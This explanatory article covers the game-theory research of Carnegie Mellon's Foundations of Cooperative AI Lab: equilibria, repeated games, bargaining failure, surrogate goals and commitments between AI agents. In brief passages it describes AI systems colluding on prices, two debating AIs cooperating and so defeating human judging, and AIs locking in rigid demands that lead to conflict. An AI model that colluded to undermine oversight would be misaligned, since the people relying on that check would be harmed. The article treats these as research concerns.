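# The Game-Theory Research of Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

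## What does the lab study, and what game theory is needed to follow it?

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group in Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Science Department. It works on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Game theorists developed the subject largely with people, firms and states in mind. FOCAL adapts it to advanced AI agents, which differ from people in ways that matter for strategy because their owners can copy them, publish their code, or run them in a simulation before letting them act.

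### The lab and its people

Carnegie Mellon announced the lab in 2022, in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and was returning from a professorship at Duke University. The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first major grant, of $500,000, to FOCAL, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research gave another $3 million. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, and above all to find ways for such agents to cooperate.

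Caspar Oesterheld was the lab's assistant director while a doctoral student, and wrote its research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), with Conitzer. Oesterheld has since finished the doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

FOCAL was still active in late 2026, but it is unclear how it was funded. The Cooperative AI Foundation dates its grant to the lab from 2021 to 2025, in a list last updated in December 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone has renewed or replaced that money. The title slide of a recent talk by Conitzer, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, names both FOCAL and a second Carnegie Mellon group, Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI). The second group is funded separately, by Coefficient Giving, and has a wider subject.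 Its *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* gives the group's purpose as identifying safety problems that present systems do not yet show.

Game theory remains part of Conitzer's work. In October 2026 Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and twelve colleagues posted *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, which models a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI assistant. The attacker and defender each have limited computing power or information, and both can hear the assistant's advice. Conitzer's slides give an example with two users. One wants to upset a coworker and asks for strategies. The other fears that a coworker will try to upset them and asks what strategies to expect. If the assistant gives everyone the same advice, it cannot help the second user as much as possible without also helping the first as much as possible.

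The lab studies bargaining failure, in which agents that would all gain from a deal do not reach one, and the binding commitments that might prevent or cause such failures. It also studies programs that read each other's code, or simulate each other, before they act. Another topic is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that are certain to leave every player at least as well off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced that idea in 2021, before Carnegie Mellon announced the lab. The lab also asks which notions of equilibrium suit agents that can forget, or that can meet copies of themselves. Conitzer notes in the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* that the lab also works on decision theory and on self-locating belief, which is what an agent should believe about which copy it is, or where and when it is running.

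### Games, dominance and equilibrium

Despite its name, the lab mostly uses noncooperative game theory. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions form when a mechanism already enforces their agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to know how cooperation can arise without one, so they start from players who each pursue their own objective.

The basic object is the normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose at once, without seeing what the others choose. The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, which need not be selfish. For example, a charity's payoff may be the number of people it has helped.

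The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version below, player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives a higher payoff in both cases, so cooperating is a strictly dominated action, which means that some other strategy gives the player a strictly higher payoff whatever the other players do. The same holds for player 2. A player who cares only about the payoffs in the table therefore has no reason to cooperate, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3.

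Conitzer and Oesterheld give another example, in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value spending on climate change at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each values the outcome at 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each values it at 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean their own streets, although each would be better off if both gave to the climate.

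A player using a pure strategy chooses one action with certainty, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities, such as 0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting. Players judge a mixed strategy by its expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Random choice matters in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any predictable move.

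A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, write *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s strategy, *s*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t*ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

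An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. To compare outcomes, economists use Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave no player worse off and, if strict, leave at least one player better off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the table is a strict Pareto improvement, since both payoffs rise from 1 to 3. The players cannot get there by switching one at a time, because whoever switches first drops from 1 to 0.

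Chicken raises a different difficulty. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver therefore does best to swerve if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. This gives the game two equilibria in pure strategies, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight, so neither equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on the other. If both drivers act on that preference, both go straight and crash. Game theorists call the problem of which equilibrium to play, or to expect, equilibrium selection.

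### What repetition can do

Many game theorists explain human cooperation by pointing out that people meet again. Someone who cheats a neighbour today may gain from it, but the neighbour will remember. The theory of repeated games formalizes this idea. The players play the same game in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and they multiply the payoff of round *t* by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A patient player has a γ near 1. The discount factor can also represent the probability, after each round, that there will be another.

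A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. One simple strategy is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until any player defects and then defects forever.

Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma use grim trigger. Each then receives 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). Now let one player consider defecting. It gets 4 in that round. From the next round on the other player defects, and the best reply is to defect too, for a payoff of 1 per round. The deviation is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

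3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. With a discount factor of 1/2, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5, so the players cooperate. At 1/5, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so cooperation fails. The same comparison applies to defecting in any later round. The threat is also believable, because permanent defection by both players is itself an equilibrium, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment once a defection has happened.

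Grim trigger supports full cooperation, but patient players can also sustain many other outcomes. The folk theorem is a family of results showing that every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure alone can be reached in some equilibrium. The versions differ over borderline cases and how patient the players must be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure 1 per round by always defecting. The players could therefore cooperate in every round, for 3 each. They could also repeat a four-round cycle in which both cooperate three times and then player 1 alone defects, which gives player 1 an average of 3.25 and player 2 an average of 2.25. Player 2 would accept this if the alternative were permanent defection at 1 per round. The same cycle with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as is permanent defection by both players.

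### Why the lab looks beyond repetition

Conitzer and Oesterheld regard repeated play as an incomplete answer. Their simplest reason is that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and a player who expects no later round has no future cooperation to lose.

Even when the game does repeat, having many equilibria causes problems. In the example above, each player may insist on the cycle that favours itself. Each then sees the other defect when it expected cooperation and starts to punish, and the resulting play may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is thus somewhat like Chicken. Using learning algorithms to choose an equilibrium does not reliably help. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games, although cooperative equilibria were available. Other methods that make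 cooperation possible also tend to leave bad equilibria alongside the good ones, so equilibrium selection is a problem again in most of the lab's later work.

Whether repetition can sustain cooperation also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid each player 2.5 instead of the 3 in the table, the minimum discount factor needed would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. A small change in patience that crosses the threshold switches the outcome between permanent cooperation and none.

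In 2015, Moon and Conitzer found a similar abrupt loss of cooperation in a larger setting, in work that the lab's agenda describes. Their players interact on a social network through which news spreads. If player 1 defects on player 2, player 3 may hear of it from player 2 and then defect on player 1 as well, which gives player 1 more reason to cooperate in the first place. Moon and Conitzer gave an algorithm that finds the largest set of players who can sustain cooperation, and proved that this set is unique. When they gradually varied the model's parameters in experiments, they found a phase transition in which the cooperating set jumped from all the players to none. A chain reaction would explain this jump, since each player who stops cooperating removes part of the threat that kept the others cooperating. The model is stylised, so the experiments do not show that real networks of AI agents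 would collapse in this way, but they do show that steady cooperation is weak evidence of a safe margin, because it can look the same just before the transition as it does far from it.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

If a game has many equilibria, one remedy is to compute the best one and have everybody play it. Whether this is practical depends on how the amount of computation grows with the size of the game, which the lab's papers describe using computational complexity.

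Computer scientists treat a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved this way. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however long it takes to find. One example is whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which the payoffs add up to at least 10, because anyone given such an equilibrium can verify it quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

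Researchers use a different label for the problem of finding any one equilibrium, because Nash proved that one always exists. The class PPAD covers a family of searches for solutions that are guaranteed to exist. Such a search is like following a road on an enormous map of one-way roads, where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A traveller who starts at a junction with a road out but none in must eventually reach an end, but may have to pass an astronomical number of junctions first. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest searches of this type, and most researchers take the label as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

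Computing one Nash equilibrium of a two-player normal-form game is PPAD-complete, while computing an optimal one is NP-hard. Conitzer and his doctoral adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, proved hardness results for optimal equilibria well before the lab existed. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the gap between the two problems is one reason AI researchers have mostly been content to compute or learn any equilibrium at all. Repeating a two-player game makes an equilibrium easier to find because, by the folk theorem, the players can sustain a feasible pattern of play by agreeing on it and punishing deviations. The problem is more complicated with three or more players.

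An NP-hardness result about a game rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. It does not by itself show that the running time must grow exponentially. It also concerns only the worst case, so the best equilibrium of a particular game, especially a small one such as Chicken, may be easy to find.

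## Why did the lab choose these problems?

Conitzer and Oesterheld open their 2023 agenda with a game that has an easily found but terrible equilibrium. They use it to answer an objection to the whole project, which is that game theory would have little left to explain if AI safety researchers succeed in their efforts to align AI systems. Aligned systems would each have objectives that match what people want, so one might expect them to have no conflicts.

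### Aligned agents in a bad equilibrium

In the game, two AI agents each provide part of a service. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 7 as the quality level of its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, *q*, is the lower of the two numbers. People want *q* as high as possible, but they are not players. Each agent receives *q* plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, 2 if both chose the same level, or 0 if it chose the higher level.

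The table below gives the payoffs for four of the eight levels, with agent 1 choosing the row.

| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers the overall quality by 1 but raises its bonus from 2 to 4, so it gets 10. The other agent now gets only 6. Its best reply is to drop to 5, which gets it 9, and the first agent then does best by dropping to 4. This continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each. Neither agent can then gain by raising its own level, because the overall quality would stay at 0 and the agent would lose its bonus.

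Choosing at random does not help the agents. Suppose that in some equilibrium at least one agent sometimes chooses a level above 0, and take the highest level that either ever chooses. If both agents sometimes choose it, either could raise its expected payoff by playing one level lower instead. If only one does, that agent could raise its expected payoff by playing the other's highest level instead. In both cases, the strategies are not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is therefore for both agents to choose 0, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms, in which each agent considers only its own payoff, would converge to it.

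The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld call the agents almost perfectly aligned with the human objective. That overstates the alignment in this version, where the bonus of up to 4 is large compared with the quality range of 7, but they point out that adding levels can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. With levels from 0 to 1,000 and the same bonus, two agents at the top get 1,002 each, and either could get 1,003 by dropping one level. The only equilibrium still gives each agent 2, although the bonus is now 0.4% of the range.

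The result depends on the steps between levels being small. If the only levels were 0 and 7, an agent that undercut the other would reduce its payoff from 9 to 4, so both choosing 7 would be an equilibrium. Undercutting benefits an agent only if it gives up less than half the bonus by moving down one step.

The same payoffs can describe two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' interests differ slightly. Oesterheld considers this the central case. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, he described two companies or governments that each build an AI system, and the systems then interact with partly conflicting aims. He said existential risk was most of his motivation, and gave the example of nuclear-armed governments that let AI systems make some of their decisions in a dispute.

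Programs have already done damage by interacting. The agenda cites the flash crash of 2010, in which the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. In a December 2023 talk, Conitzer added the case of two Amazon booksellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's. One set its price just below its competitor's, while the other charged about 1.27 times its competitor's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter. At that rate, a $35 book would pass $24 million in about 60 rounds, and the price of one biology book did reach $24 million. The programs followed fixed rules and did not respond to incentives, so this was not a Traveler's Dilemma, but it supports the weaker claim that two programs can together produce a result that neither owner wanted.

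### Could aligned AI solve the problem for us?

Filan also objected that people could build a very capable aligned AI and ask it how to avoid bad equilibria. Oesterheld accepted this for well-defined technical tasks, such as finding better algorithms for computing good equilibria in three-player games, but gave two reasons for working on the lab's problems anyway. First, the problems are conceptual and hard to hand over as a task with a checkable answer, though this reason will weaken if AI systems become good at conceptual research. Second, competence does not protect an agent from a bad equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium, each player is already responding as well as possible to the others, so training agents to respond better to their surroundings can leave them in the same equilibrium.

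Filan also suggested that agents could simply talk, or set up a way to enforce agreements. Oesterheld mostly agreed for games in which one good outcome stands out, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma where players can pay ten cents for a mechanism that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. He was more worried about asymmetric games, where the players would still have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to enforce.

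This is also where Oesterheld sees the sharpest difference from ordinary game theory. An economist predicting human behaviour can say that people will play some equilibrium without saying which one, but someone building a learning agent has to pick a training method, and in doing so also picks a way of choosing among equilibria, even if they don't realise it.

### Agents that need not resemble people

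The agenda's second, more hopeful argument is that AI agents can cooperate in ways that people hardly could, because designers can copy them, publish their code, simulate them, erase their memory and choose their goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld order the agenda roughly from repeated games, which also suit people, to methods that seem far-fetched for people but may suit AI. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Conitzer says that researchers often overlook these methods because they take the human condition as their model when they design AI agents. He adds that the methods have a drawback, since many of the researchers' own intuitions about games, decisions and beliefs stop being reliable.

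The idea goes back to *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019), which argued that the people who build AI systems have to decide who the agents in a situation are, what they want and how they form beliefs. Economists and AI researchers usually take all three as given. Conitzer wrote the paper at Duke University, with support from the US National Science Foundation, three years before Carnegie Mellon announced the lab.

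Self-driving cars were his main example. Cars of one make may share software updates and driving data, so it is awkward to say that each contains a separate agent. Yet an owner may expect her car to protect her first and keep her location private. The manufacturer could build cars that share all their data but favour their own occupants, or cars that weigh everyone's safety equally but share little data. Cars that favour their occupants might even save more lives overall, if that led more people to buy a safer technology.

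Memory is another design choice. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they once knew, partly because nobody can make a human player forget a chosen fact. Making software forget is easy, and it can be useful. Developers of poker programs already used imperfect recall to keep their computations manageable, and Conitzer suggested it for protecting privacy, such as when a device passes to a new user. But an agent whose memory has been erased may be unable to tell whether it has faced the same decision before, so its designer must also decide what it should believe.

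The 2019 paper has only one sentence on agents that read each other's code or make commitments conditional on others' commitments, though both ideas later became prominent in the lab's work. The paper also discusses how to combine many people's judgments into one objective for an AI system, a topic the 2023 agenda leaves out.

Changing where one agent ends and another begins can itself make cooperation possible. Conitzer's slides from the lab's early days, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, describe an example from his work with Catherine Moon. Two players serve together on two committees, each with a chair. Repetition cannot sustain cooperation in either committee alone, or in the two combined if the same player chairs both. It can if each player chairs one, because what a player stands to lose in one role can then outweigh its temptation to defect in the other.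 A designer of software agents is free to look for the best assignment of roles, although finding it is NP-hard in general.

The difference between AI agents and people is one of degree, as Oesterheld conceded when Filan asked whether a company could use the same methods by giving instructions to one of its departments. Organisations have written rules, and outsiders can partly predict what the US Congress will do by asking its members. AI makes it easier to imagine and study the extreme case, in which one player reads another's entire decision procedure. However, coordination could be harder for AI agents that meet for the first time, because they may lack the conventions that people use to choose among equilibria, such as which side of the road to drive on.

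### Threats and the origin of surrogate goals

The lab's interest in bargaining, by contrast, came through Oesterheld and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that others aim their threats at it instead of at what the agent originally cared about. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, independently had a similar idea.

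The lab chose these problems because it feared what might happen if someone carried out a threat. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* counted extortion and escalating conflict between agents among the important sources of s-risk. He hoped that threats against a deliberately meaningless goal would do little damage even if an agent carried them out. Oesterheld later developed the idea more formally and generally as safe Pareto improvements.

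The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda already included credible commitments, program equilibrium and peaceful bargaining through surrogate goals by the time it published *Our plans for 2020*. The lab later studied all three. According to the center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, at the end of 2020 it was also exploring whether to found an academic institute at a university, and was in contact with several. It was considering the intersection of decision theory and AI as one subject for the institute. The same review lists Oesterheld and Conitzer's first paper on safe Pareto improvements among the center's public research for the year, although both worked at Duke by then. According to a footnote, Oesterheld had developed some of the ideas at the Foundational Research Institute, one of the center's predecessors.

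A year later the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that it had helped set up FOCAL. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says that the Center for Emerging Risk Research based its $3 million grant to Carnegie Mellon partly on CLR's recommendations. CLR's fund had also given Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study in computer science.

The lab's two founding grants came largely from one donor. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed the $3 million in September 2021 and renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The rest came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, to which the same nonprofit had committed $15 million in May 2021. The foundation now calls the donor Macroscopic Ventures. The donor was also a major supporter of the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose staff helped set up the foundation.

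### Stated reasons and likely influences

Nobody involved publicly gave s-risks as a reason for founding the lab. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, Conitzer said that independent AI systems did not yet interact often, but that he expected them to interact much more and to control more decisions. The donor said that AI would play a growing part in society and that cooperative intelligence should be an important part of it. The Cooperative AI Foundation came closest to the Center on Long-Term Risk's concerns when it described its grant as helping to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The 2023 agenda cites a research agenda by the Center's Jesse Clifton, but does not mention astronomical suffering or surrogate goals.

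Oesterheld very probably brought the bargaining topics with him, since he had worked on them before he joined Conitzer. The Center had advised on the grant, so the donor probably supported the lab partly because its subject matched the Center's priorities. There is much less reason to think that the money determined what the lab studied, because Conitzer had described his interest in imperfect recall and designed agents in 2019, and the work on safe Pareto improvements began before either grant.

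Judging by the agenda's headings, another reason was that Conitzer and Oesterheld already had results on these problems. After repeated games, the agenda turns to disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options. Conitzer had published on this with Yuan Deng. The next heading is cooperation between copies, and Conitzer and Oesterheld had worked with Abram Demski on how an agent might learn to cooperate with its copy. The heading on reading code includes a program that simulates its opponent, which Oesterheld had already designed. The last two headings are self-locating beliefs, on which the two had written together, and equilibrium selection, where the agenda draws on Conitzer's hardness results with Sandholm.

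Several of these headings do describe the lab's later research. The work on copies led to a paper on agents that observe how similar they are to each other, and Oesterheld discussed that paper with Filan in 2023. In *49*, Filan (2026) interviewed him again, this time about program equilibrium, including programs that simulate each other. Questions about forgetful agents led to research on which equilibrium concepts suit them.

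The agenda has no heading for bargaining or safe Pareto improvements, although the first paper on safe Pareto improvements was over two years old when the agenda appeared. The agenda's framing is a likelier explanation than low interest, since Conitzer's slides include safe Pareto improvements among the techniques that do not fit humans. The agenda is about how agents can reach cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides can recognise the good outcome. A safe Pareto improvement can also work without bringing about cooperation, by making a conflict less harmful if one occurs. The closest heading is equilibrium selection, which covers the difficulty but not this remedy.

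In April 2026, Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and colleagues applied the idea to agents built on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ten years after Oesterheld first proposed it. Conitzer and Clifton were also co-authors. Clifton and Riché had both worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Why theory, and when cooperation is harmful

Conitzer and Oesterheld recognise that one could study cooperative AI in other ways, such as by running experiments or examining how people cooperate. They prefer to start from game theory because it supplies a language for any situation in which several agents pursue their own objectives. They give this reason only briefly, but other parts of their work add to it. According to the agenda, people who cooperate in experiments where standard theory predicts they will not may fear meeting their partner again or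 being judged, or may feel that taking the money is wrong. An AI agent might have none of these motives. In his slides, Conitzer asks whether giving agents prosocial inclinations would be a real solution or wishful thinking, and whether human cognitive limits protect people in games such as the Traveler's Dilemma.

Filan objected that game theory predicts human behaviour poorly, explains little about communication and often leaves several equilibria possible. Oesterheld agreed that many of these are real problems that game theorists have found hard to solve, but he thought the model of a rational agent might fit the AI systems that worry him better than it fits people. Theory alone cannot test this conjecture about future systems.

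The agenda also includes the caveat that people do not always want AI systems to cooperate. Customers benefit when firms compete on price, and firms increasingly let algorithms set their prices, which may learn to collude. Some proposals for AI safety also depend on competition. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in each side's case. This method could fail if the two systems worked together. Conitzer and Oesterheld take the standpoint of someone who wants cooperation, but they note that many of the same questions matter to someone who wants to prevent it. A method that lets two charities' programs cooperate by reading each other's code could also help two sellers' programs keep prices high.

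## Why might capable AI agents fail to reach a bargain, and can binding promises help?

Bargaining can fail even when every party loses from the failure and all of them know it. Chicken is a simple case. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
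| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium as well as the two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves. Suppose player 2 dares with probability *p*. Player 1 then expects −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p* from daring, and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* from swerving. Player 1 will choose at random only if these are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/6. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium both players dare with probability 1/6 and crash with probability 1/36. Each expects 8/3, for a total of 16/3, while every outcome except a crash gives a total of 6.

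A coin flip would do better. If it lands heads, player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Each player's expected payoff is then 3. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the player who is supposed to swerve knows that the other will dare, and prefers the payoff of 1 from swerving to the −9 from also daring.

The players may still turn the coin flip down. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will dare with probability *q*. Player 1 then expects 5 − 14*q* from daring, which is more than the 3 it expects from the coin flip whenever *q* is below 1/7. At *q* = 1/10, for example, it expects 3.6. If player 2 thinks the same about player 1, both refuse the coin flip, both dare, and each gets −9. Each acts sensibly given its own beliefs, although those beliefs cannot both be right. The beliefs need only be slightly optimistic, since 1/7 is just below the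 equilibrium probability of 1/6.

Comparing beliefs beforehand may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a player can claim to expect its favourite equilibrium, whatever it really believes, to persuade the other to give way.

### Private information

Much of the work on why capable agents might fight comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, not the lab. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why agents that maximise their expected payoff would ever end up with one outcome when they all prefer another. His answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations of war. Apart from a few cases he considers implausible, he finds three causes: miscoordination (as in the game of Chicken), private information, and an inability to make binding promises.

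A made-up dispute shows how private information can lead to war. Countries A and B both want a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If B is strong, it would win half the time, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B. If B is weak, it would win one time in five, so war is worth 20 − 10 = 10. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.8. A makes a single offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as war.

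A could offer B 40, which B would always accept, and keep 60. Or it could offer 10. A weak B accepts and A keeps 90, while a strong B fights and A gets 40. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 to A on average, so A makes it despite the one-in-five chance of war. If war comes, each country gets 40, although an even split would have given each 50.

A cannot rely on B's claim to be strong, because a weak B would say the same. If proof is possible, a strong B provides it, and A can infer that a silent B is weak. AI agents might be unusually good at proving their strength, because they could let others inspect copies of them. Sometimes, though, the proof would also reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. Clifton suggests that the agents could then let their copies inspect each other and report back only what is needed for a deal.

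He also gives reasons why this might not work. Early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build successors transparent enough to prevent one. Or they may fear falling behind if they take the time to build them. And an agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that others could only discover it through computationally intensive simulations.

### Disagreement about what is fair

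Even agents that know each other's payoffs and want to be fair can fail to agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

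Someone who wants the largest total payoff will choose Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. A third standard, proposed by John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two players' gains. A fair coin flip between the concerts does this, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert alone. All three standards are impartial, meaning the choice would be the same if the players swapped places. In a symmetric game, a fair coin flip would be acceptable under all three, but here they lead to different choices.

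Stastny and colleagues then tested what happens when different developers train agents separately. They used two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. In one, each agent takes into account how its opponent will learn. In the other, an agent learns to maximise a measure of joint welfare and to punish an opponent that departs from it. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both used the same welfare measure, and much worse if they used different ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, some agents mistook an opponent's use of a different welfare measure for cheating and punished it.

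The experiments were small. The agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, so private information cannot explain their failures to coordinate. The researchers reduced these failures by giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare measures and letting it switch when it noticed that its opponent was using a different one. Coordination then failed only if the two sets had no measure in common. This flexibility helps agents avoid more conflicts, but it also lets opponents exploit them, because an agent that accepts two measures will end up following the one its opponent prefers if the opponent accepts only that one.

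### Incompatible commitments

A player of Chicken can exploit this by becoming stubborn on purpose. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best reply is to swerve and take a payoff of 1. Both drivers therefore want to do this first. If each throws out the wheel before seeing the other do so, they crash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which Anthony DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an AI version of this. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it. If one AI does this and the other sees it in time, the other will do best to accept 40%. But checking takes a while, so both may lock in their demands before either has seen the other's, and the demands then add up to 120%.

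An obvious fix is to make the promise conditional. Each AI could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would back down. But if one AI knows that its rival has adopted this policy, it can commit to demanding 90%, and the rival will back down. Because promising to back down invites higher demands, an AI may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. If both reason this way, they are again committed to incompatible demands. The choice between a rigid and a flexible commitment is itself much like Chicken.

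Yudkowsky has suggested a partial remedy: giving in only some of the time. Suppose conflict is worth nothing to either side, and an AI considers an even split fair. It could accept a demand for 60% with a probability just below 5/6. The demand is then worth just under 50% on average to the AI that makes it, so that AI gains nothing by asking for too much. But a rival that believes 60% is its fair share may ask for it anyway, and the two will then fight slightly more than one time in six.

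Clifton argues that no improvement in credibility or disclosure will remove this cause of conflict, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Agents could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to try another round of bargaining before fighting if their commitments clash. Better commitment technology could also make things worse, for example by encouraging agents to threaten each other more often. These arguments show that rational agents could end up in such conflicts, but not how often they would.

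### When one player can commit

Binding promises are still the natural remedy for some failures. In Clifton's example, two countries want the same holy site, which they cannot divide. They could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site. Unlike the coin flip in Chicken, this lottery works only if both countries can bind themselves to accept its result.

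Economists have long studied the simplest kind of commitment, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees this and responds. They call it Stackelberg commitment, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm can gain by fixing its output before its competitor does. In Chicken, the leader commits to daring and gets 5, the follower swerves and gets 1, and nobody crashes. Conitzer and Sandholm were the first to ask how hard it is to compute the leader's best commitment. In a two-player normal-form game, an algorithm can compute the leader's best mixed strategy in polynomial time. Others have used such methods to plan security.

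A binding commitment works in Chicken because only one player can make one. It does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, even if the leader commits to cooperating, the follower gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

### Disarmament

Two players can sometimes do better by taking turns verifiably giving up some of their own actions before they play, as Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied in *Disarmament Games*. Giving up an action can help a player if it leads the other to act differently, for example by giving something up in turn, even though having more options usually does not hurt.

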